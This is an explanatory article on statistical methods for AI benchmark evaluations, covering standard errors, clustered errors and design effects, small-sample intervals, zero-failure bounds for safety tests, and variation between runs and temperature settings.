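# Statistical rigor in AI evaluations: error bars, variance and significance

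## What a benchmark score estimates and what its error bar means

An evaluation, or eval, is a test of an AI system. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Evaluators give these to a model and score its responses. The MATH benchmark contains mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains 164 short Python programming exercises. The published result is usually the average score over the questions, such as 65.5% correct. Developers quote these averages when they release a model, and leaderboards use them to rank models, sometimes when their scores differ by less than a percentage point.

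Such an average depends partly on luck. A different set of equally suitable problems would have produced a somewhat different number. So would a second attempt at the same problems, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. An error bar estimates how large this chance error is likely to be. Most AI evaluators still don't report one, although pollsters and medical researchers routinely do.

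The usual starting point is *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a November 2024 paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic. Miller objected that the field ran evaluations as contests for the highest score, putting the winner in bold type and often not testing whether its lead was more than noise. He treated an evaluation as an experiment and took formulas from other sciences for measuring the uncertainty in one model's score, comparing two models, and deciding how many questions a test needs. Nearly all of these methods are old, but applying them to benchmarks depends on an assumption about where the questions come from, which needs more scrutiny than the formulas do.

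### From question scores to a standard error

Write s for a model's score on a single question: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or something in between where the benchmark gives partial credit. The average of the n question scores is the benchmark score. The variance of the scores, Var(s), measures how widely they spread: it is the average squared distance between a question's score and the overall average (statisticians divide by n − 1 instead of n, which hardly matters for large n). If the questions are independent of one another, lucky and unlucky results partly cancel, and the variance of the average is only Var(s)/n. Taking the square root turns this back into the units of the score and gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average:

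SE = √(Var(s) / n)

For right-or-wrong questions there is a shortcut. If a model gets a share p of the questions right, then a share p of the scores lie 1 − p above the average and the rest lie p below it. The average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). So:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The shortcut fails when questions allow partial credit. A model that earned exactly half credit on every question would have no spread in its scores, yet p(1 − p) would be 0.25, its maximum. Miller found this mistake in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, one of the few reports of the time to include confidence intervals. Meta used the right-or-wrong formula throughout, which tends to make the intervals for partial-credit scores too wide.

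Two of the scores that Miller made up for an imaginary model show how much the number of questions matters.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 0.7 points | 64.2% to 66.8% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 2.9 points | 77.9% to 89.3% |

Miller's table lists 3.2 points for HumanEval, but the formula gives 2.9. Because the formula divides by the square root of n, halving the error takes four times as many questions. HumanEval would need about 3,000 exercises to match the precision of MATH in this example.

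### Reading a 95% interval

The last column of the table is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, even when each score is only zero or one. The approximation becomes poor when there are few questions, and the formula gives too small a standard error when questions come in related groups.

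The 95% describes the method for computing the interval. If many evaluators each drew their own 164 exercises from the same large pool, tested the same model and computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average over the pool. Statisticians call this success rate the coverage of the interval. Any single published interval either contains the true value or misses it, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone. Claiming that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 77.9% and 89.3% also requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the test.

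If a second evaluator repeats the evaluation, their score will fall inside the first evaluator's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because both scores have chance error. The interval is therefore too narrow to forecast where 95% of repeat scores would land, though people often read it that way.

### Why a fixed set of questions has a sampling error

A sceptic could ask what there is to be uncertain about. The model answered 164 exercises and got 137 right, and anyone can check the count. Miller's reply is that the count is only a means of learning about something larger. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

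1. The benchmark's questions stand for a larger pool of similar questions, the super-population.
2. The questions are like independent random draws from that pool.
3. The reader of the score wants to know how the model does on the pool.

Miller describes the pool of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and uses it to generalize from particular questions to the skill behind them. Such a pool is easy to accept for Python exercises, since anyone can imagine thousands more of the same kind. It is harder to accept for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions meant to be difficult even for specialists, because the questions span dozens of subjects and it is unclear what else would belong in the pool. The pool could be defined as whatever the same authors would have produced by the same procedure. That makes the premise true almost by definition, but the score then generalizes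 to the output of that procedure, and not necessarily to "expert knowledge".

Taken literally, the claim about random draws is false for most benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, including 7.0% that used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was readily available. Choosing questions non-randomly can skew a benchmark systematically. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest that evaluators often reuse as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

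Some evaluations do use a real random draw. BenchCAD is a collection of 17,900 programs that define industrial parts, and in one of its tests a model must write such a program from pictures of the part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report it published with those models in September, gives results for a random subset of 1,000 parts. Because the pool is an actual list, Anthropic could check the sample against it. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores on the subset had historically come within 0.01 of scores on the full set. Most benchmarks don't allow this check. Their standard errors are right if the authors' choices resemble a random draw from the pool the reader has in mind, and the formula can't be used to detect when they don't.

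The remaining assumption is that the reader cares about the whole pool of possible questions, not only those in the benchmark. Suppose a licensing authority publishes every question it will ever use in its driving-theory test, and a driving school wants an AI tutor that knows the answers. Only the published questions matter to the school. If the tutor gives the same answer to a question every time, its score on the full list has no chance error, and an interval computed from √(p(1 − p)/n) would describe uncertainty that does not exist. Most readers of benchmark scores, however, care about questions outside the benchmark. Someone who picks a model for its HumanEval score, for example, wants it to write programs that are not in HumanEval. The argument holds for these readers if the benchmark questions are roughly a random draw from the pool.

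### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A benchmark score can estimate two different quantities, and each needs its own error bar. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, formally distinguishes them. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score over the super-population of similar questions. The best estimates of the two are often nearly the same number, but their uncertainty differs.

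The variance of the scores has two parts. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. Both affect an estimate of generalized accuracy, but only prediction noise affects an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed.

In an example from Miller, a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score is then 1/4, of which 1/12 is data noise and 1/6 is prediction noise. With 200 such questions and one attempt at each, the standard error is 3.5 points for generalized accuracy and 2.9 points for benchmark accuracy. With ten attempts at each question, the prediction noise falls to a tenth, and the standard errors become 2.2 and 0.9 points. Enough attempts would bring the error in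 benchmark accuracy close to zero, but the error in generalized accuracy can't fall below 2.0 points with only 200 questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares methods on GPQA-Diamond. The ordinary formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator can then be confident that one model is better at the benchmark's questions without knowing whether it is better at questions of that kind in general.

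The NIST team's preferred tool for generalized accuracy is the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields and rare in AI evaluation. In a basic version, each language model has an ability a, each question has a difficulty d, and the chance p of a right answer follows from the gap between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1 however large the gap between them gets. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, typically a bell curve, that represents the super-population of questions. Fitting the equation to all the answers yields estimates of the abilities and the spread of difficulties. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over that whole spread, including questions nobody has written yet. On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave estimates similar to the plain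 averages, with the narrowest intervals of the methods NIST compared. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, and is only worth having if they fit the data. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

The fitted difficulties for the 22 models were particularly high on chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, and were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On Penguins, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more from one question to another, a difference that the right-or-wrong formula would ignore. Repeated attempts would therefore improve the precision of the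 Formal Fallacies estimate more, while extra questions would help more for Penguins.

### How often evaluators report uncertainty

In the best count, Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of 445 papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that clearly did not qualify, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers narrowed those to 445 and coded each one against a common list of questions. The coding involved judgement, and on 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement across all the questions was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). That much disagreement is still unlikely to turn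 16% into a majority.

The review covered neither companies' own reports on their models nor benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The summary table in Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives averages over five trials for most benchmarks and bolds the best score in each row, but it has no error bars. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89.1%. The right-or-wrong formula gives a standard error of up to 1.8 points for either score.

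Anthropic reports 95% intervals on several charts and standard errors for two command-line benchmarks. The standard error is 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, and 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70. Anthropic attributes most of the Terminal-Bench-Science error to differences between tasks. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 figure matches √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the total number of attempts (660 to 990) instead of the number of tasks. If Anthropic computed it that way, it probably understates the uncertainty in generalized accuracy, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent samples of tasks.

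Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash describes averaging several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance. This reduces prediction noise but not data noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that the statistical tools already exist but that adoption is uneven.

Official guidance is beginning to make similar recommendations. In January 2026 NIST released a draft of voluntary practices for running benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and advises organizations not to draw conclusions beyond what the benchmark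 was meant to cover.

### Errors that no interval includes

A standard error estimates how much a score would vary by chance. It does not account for bias, which pushes scores consistently in one direction. When a score is biased, adding questions narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Leaked questions are the best-known case. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. If 250 of the 5,000 questions behind the 65.5% score had leaked and the model now got all of those right, its score would rise by about 1.7 points. That is more than the 1.3 points the original interval extends on either side of the score, yet the standard error would barely change. Leaks are hard to rule out. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 problems taken from mathematics papers posted in June 2026, it acknowledged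 that the model's training data might include some of those papers. Researchers can check for leaks by testing models on new questions of the same type. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops in performance when researchers did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and think contamination is the likely cause. To guard against leaks, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported.

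Faulty questions and answer keys usually lower scores. CritPt is a benchmark of 71 research problems in theoretical physics, and Anthropic had experts correct ambiguities, missing information or typos in 31 of them. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, Anthropic found that hidden tests written around one reference solution had rejected other, equally valid solutions. If such a fault causes a model to be marked wrong on every attempt, the model's results will look consistent and the error bar will not widen to reflect the fault.

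Even a benchmark with sound questions, correct answers and no leaks may not measure what people think it measures. NIST gives the example of claims about mathematical reasoning that rest on accuracy on maths problems. In comments on the draft guidance, scholars at Princeton said their preliminary findings from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models were consistent with reports of a gap between benchmark performance and results in real use. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% presented some evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

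## Error bars when questions are related or few

The formula √(Var(s)/n) is unreliable when questions are related or few, as they are in many benchmarks. Related questions partly repeat the same information, but the formula treats them as independent. With few questions, the formula can produce an interval of zero width. Both problems usually make a score look more precise than it is.

### Clustered standard errors

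MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so we learn less from ten versions of one problem than from ten different problems. A group of related questions like this is called a cluster. Reading tests such as DROP and RACE-H also have clusters, because they ask several questions about each passage.

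To allow for this, Miller borrows the clustered standard error from the social sciences. It treats whole clusters, instead of single questions, as independent draws from the super-population. The formula starts from the simple standard error SE and adds a term for questions that share a cluster:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the benchmark score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. A pair adds a positive product if both questions score on the same side of the average, and a negative one if they score on opposite sides. If scores within clusters are uncorrelated, the products cancel out on average, leaving the simple standard error. If all m questions in each cluster always get the same score as each other, a cluster carries only as much information as one question, and the formula gives √(Var(s)/C),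 where C is the number of clusters.

Miller computed both standard errors, in percentage points, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column shows how many independent questions would have given the same precision, calculated as the number of questions divided by the squared ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
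|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H, and scores on questions about the same passage are more strongly correlated. Meta's Llama 3 report calculated its confidence intervals as if questions were independent, so Miller expects the intervals for reading tests to be too narrow.

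### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a shorter formula for clusters of equal size. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions in each cluster and r is the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same cluster. Each question contributes its own variance, plus a fraction r of that variance for each of the other m − 1 questions in its cluster. Suppose a benchmark has 10 templates with 10 variants of each, and r is 0.74. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval should be √7.66, or about 2.8, times as wide as it would be if the problems were independent. Writing ten more variants of each template would hardly help, because the 200 problems would still be equivalent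 to about 13 independent ones.

The value 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026), which checked such predictions against real results. One of its benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school mathematics questions into templates and generates variants of each. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer every problem 64 times, then assembled 1,000 random test sets of 100 problems for each of four designs. The designs had the same mix of difficulty but drew on different numbers of templates. Because Qiu knew the score on the whole pool, he or she could count how often each interval contained it.

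| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the simple 95% interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The simple interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, although the spread of scores more than tripled. With ten templates, it missed the true value about half the time.

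The spread grew by a factor of 3.5, more than the 2.8 that the design effect predicts. The design-effect formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but GSM-Symbolic has only 250. Test sets that use 100 of them overlap considerably, so their scores vary less than the formula predicts. This unusually small baseline spread makes the increase larger and helps explain why the 100-template design's coverage was above 95%. When Qiu accounted for the limited supply and estimated r from only 15 of the original questions, the predicted increase was 3.49-fold, compared with 3.52-fold measured on the other 85. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

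Clusters matter far less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories (software projects). Across the published results of 129 systems, the median r within a repository was about 0.034. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set. But even a small correlation can have a large effect when clusters are large. If the 500 tasks were split equally among the repositories, the design effect would be about 2.4, and an interval meant to generalize to other repositories would need to be about one and a half times as wide. The actual split is unequal, which makes the design effect larger.

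### Too few clusters

The last column of the GSM-Symbolic table uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Here it repeatedly draws whole templates from the test set, allowing repeats, and records how much the average changes. It worked well with 50 templates, but with ten its intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench, coverage was 53% for test sets from two repositories and zero for test sets from one. A single repository gives no information about how repositories differ, and resampling it returns the same tasks every time, so the interval has no width.

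Earlier results can supply that information. Qiu estimated r from other data and multiplied the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. For pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with repeated templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench.

The correction did not work for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. One likely reason is that the estimates of r ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot. Qiu could not rule out that the correction also omits something that matters for pass@16.

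A pilot also costs money. The one for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for a single evaluation, so it is worthwhile only for a team that will reuse the estimate. On SWE-bench the pilot is free because other developers have published their results for each task, and three earlier systems were nearly as useful as ten. However, the estimate describes a typical system, and r varied considerably between systems.

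### Deciding whether to cluster

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that, for a simple average, the decision to cluster depends on how the sample was drawn. Correlation between scores within a group is not a sufficient reason. If researchers first choose some clusters and then take units only from those, they should cluster. If they draw individual units at random from the whole population, the ordinary standard error is correct however similar the members of a cluster are, and clustering would make the interval too wide, possibly by a lot.

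In an earlier draft of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) showed this with a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others, so its average effect was zero. They drew 10,000 random samples, each about 1% of the population. The ordinary 95% intervals contained zero in 95% of the samples. The clustered intervals contained it in all of them, because their standard errors were seven times as large. Those larger standard errors would have been right if the 100 clusters had been sampled from a larger number of clusters. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which situation applies, so they have to know how the sample was drawn and decide which population they care about.

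The same choice arises with benchmarks. Evaluators should cluster MGSM by problem, because its 250 problems represent many others. They need not cluster by language if they care only about its ten languages, but someone who wants to predict performance in Finnish has a sample of only ten languages. Anthropic did not need to cluster its random sample of BenchCAD parts to estimate the score on the full list, even if many parts are nearly alike.

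Qiu encountered the issue on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that don't come from templates. Grouping them by subject and difficulty gave an r of 0.40. When each test set drew all its problems from 12 of the 35 groups, the simple interval covered the true score only 58% of the time. When every test set had the same mix of groups, coverage was 99%. Problems within a group were equally similar in both cases, so the difference in coverage came from the sampling.

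### Intervals for small benchmarks

Specialized benchmarks are expensive to write and often have fewer than a few hundred questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are unreliable at that size. They tested this by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then computed several kinds of interval for all 80,000 sets.

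With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed one and a half times as often as it should. The problem is worst for very strong and very weak models. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will answer all 100 questions correctly about 13% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. For a model with 50% accuracy, the simple interval has a coverage of about 94%, close to the intended 95%.

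The bootstrap did no better, because resampling 100 right answers always gives 100 right answers. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with clusters of varying difficulty. There too, intervals based on Miller's clustered errors contained the true value too rarely when the samples were small. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

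For independent right-or-wrong questions, they recommend either of two intervals. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the simple formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, corrects the step that fails. The simple formula computes the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method instead takes each possible true accuracy p, computes the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 20 out of 20, it keeps every p for which

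1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 0.192p, so p must be at least 1/1.192. The interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. For an observed score p̂ on n questions, with z = 1.96, the general formula is:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n)

On larger tests with scores not close to 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval differs little from the simple one. For 137 right answers out of 164 on HumanEval, the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, about a point lower than the simple interval.

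The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each accuracy was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After S right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval contains its middle 95%. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, which is almost the same as Wilson's but has a different meaning. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside the Bayesian interval.

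Perfect scores on small tests occur in practice. Bowyer and colleagues examined a 20-question test in which AI agents spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the simple intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The simulation draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, so the Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also simulated models that tend to do well or badly, while keeping the uniform prior for the analysis. The Bayesian intervals generally covered the truth at least as often as the simple ones, but that does not guarantee 95% coverage, because the simple intervals perform poorly. The evidence against the simple interval is stronger than the evidence for the Bayesian one, since Wilson's interval uses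 no prior and also performed well. The possible bias towards the Bayesian method matters more for clustered questions, where only the Bayesian model succeeded.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula works well on benchmarks with thousands of questions. They decline to name a minimum, because the number needed depends on the situation, and they point out that evaluators often split large benchmarks into small sub-tasks. They mainly argue that the better intervals take a few lines of code and are no worse on large samples, so nobody needs to decide whether a sample is large enough. This argument is convincing for independent right-or-wrong questions, but it does not help with benchmarks like DROP, where ignoring the clusters would distort the error bars far more than using the bell curve would.

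### Safety tests that find no failures

Small samples matter most when an evaluator reports no failures. Suppose a model gives no harmful response to any of 100 test prompts. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so a failure rate of nearly 3% is still compatible with the result. For n prompts with no failures, this one-sided 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

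By the same formula, an evaluator needs 29 trials without a failure to put the failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, according to *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared such requirements with eight widely used safety tests, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Passing all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench would put the rate below 0.57%. That bound is useful for common failures but not for rare ones, because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

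These bounds assume independent prompts, but safety tests often include many prompts written from a few templates. With ten prompts per template and an r of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 prompts give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3% to nearly 6%. Kaur regards this calculation as a rough guide and recommends a model that represents the clusters directly. When a test finds no failures, every score is the same, so r can't be estimated from the test itself and has to come from elsewhere, as in Qiu's pilots.

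Kaur found a related problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Even a very low rate on test prompts sets no limit on the rate in real use unless the prompts resemble what users write.

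### Small sets of very hard problems

Some benchmarks are small because their tasks are very hard. A model can't pass an elaborate programming task by guessing, so each success might seem to be stronger evidence of ability than a right answer on a multiple-choice test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this in the extreme case. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would complain that the sample size was one. Suppose a model without the necessary ability had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct proof. A single proof could then raise the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of up to a million. A confidence interval would also add nothing, because a problem such as P versus NP in computer science matters for its own sake, like the published questions of the driving-theory test.

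Wang argues that this reasoning does not carry over to a benchmark. If its tasks are as hard as famous open problems, a model will almost certainly fail them all, and the evaluator learns nothing. If models solve some of them, the tasks are not that special, and the score depends on which ones happened to be in the set. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a single success would prove that a model can solve at least one such task, but the Wilson interval for its success rate would be 0.3% to 8%. A model that solved 33 of the tasks would have an interval of 38% to 62%, even if nobody could guess the answers.

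Wang thinks evaluators will need to get more information from each task if they want tests to become even smaller and harder. Job interviewers also ask only a few questions, but they learn from how a candidate reaches an answer and whether it seems memorized. Most AI evaluations record only a pass or a fail, even after a model has done a lot of work.

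## Variation between runs, prompts and judges

One way to get more information from each question is to ask it several times. How much this helps depends on how the variance of a model's scores divides between prediction noise and data noise. Write x for the model's expected score on a question, meaning its average over endless attempts, and σ² for the variance of single attempts around x. By the law of total variance, the two kinds of noise add up:

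Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

Var(x) is the data noise, and E[σ²], the average of σ² over all questions, is the prediction noise. Making K attempts at each of n questions divides only the prediction noise by K:

SE = √( (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n )

### Repeated attempts

In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty (data noise 1/12, prediction noise 1/6), a second attempt at every question cuts the variance of the benchmark score by a third. Four attempts cut it by half and six by five ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Testing twice as many questions once each takes the same number of attempts as testing the original questions twice, and it halves the variance. Repeated attempts are mainly useful when the evaluator has run out of questions or only wants to know accuracy on the benchmark's own questions.

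To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator should first average the attempts at each question, then compute the standard error from those averages. Pooling all the answers treats ten attempts at one question as ten independent questions. With 200 such questions and ten attempts at each, the pooled formula gives √(0.25/2,000), or 1.1 points, which is half the correct figure.

On multiple-choice tests where the model must answer immediately, the evaluator can use the probability it gives to the correct option as the score. This removes the prediction noise entirely, so one pass through the questions achieves the full two-thirds reduction in variance. The method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning the model produced in that run.

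### Rerunning the same questions

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified change between runs. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. The study covered three models, each in two harnesses (the prompts, tools and control loop around the model) and at two randomness settings. Each of these twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each combination, the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a gain of two or three points in a single run may be only noise.

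Every run used the same 500 tasks, so these differences contain no data noise. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across runs. For that score, the right-or-wrong formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for generalized accuracy. An interval computed from the reruns would be less than half as wide as it should be for that purpose. If a model always gave the same answers, the interval would have zero width, however few questions the benchmark had.

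Prediction noise is also hard to estimate reliably from a handful of overall scores. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions, with every answer decided by a coin toss. The true standard deviation of the run averages is 5 points, but estimates based only on the five averages would mostly fall between 1.7 and 8.3 points. A better method computes the variance among the five answers to each question and averages it over the 100 questions. Its estimates would mostly fall between 4.8 and 5.2 points. Wang found that estimates from the cruder method had about 500 times the variance.

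Bjarnason and colleagues report that variation between runs sometimes increased when they turned the randomness setting down to zero, for example from 0.7 to 1.2 points for one agent. With only ten runs in each condition, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten.

Prediction noise affects scores more on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts a random-number generator). Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40. The paper describes variation of this size as standard deviations, but 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't produce a standard deviation above about 9.1 points, so 15 is more plausible as a range. On AIME 2024, the gains from several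 published methods for improving a small reasoning model were within the variation of the original model's scores.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on such tests. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME can give different results. But more runs won't make up for having only 30 problems. If their difficulty is spread as in Miller's example, data noise alone contributes a standard error of 5.3 points.

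Averaging over runs also hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which matters to users. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. The first always fails on the same 30% of tasks, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. Single attempts have the same total variance for both agents, but it is all data noise for the first and all prediction noise for the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can target a fixed set of failures, whereas unpredictable failures make an agent hard to deploy. In its other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

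### Temperature zero and hardware

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, the model always picks the token it rates most probable. Miller advises against using this setting to remove prediction noise. On a true/false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. The prediction noise disappears, but the data noise triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one ordinary attempt per question, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by repeating questions.

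Temperature zero can also bias the score. If a model's chances of answering two-choice questions correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, its expected score is 2/3 when its answers are sampled. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it correctly answers every question where its chance was above one half. Those are three quarters of the questions, so the expected score rises to 3/4.

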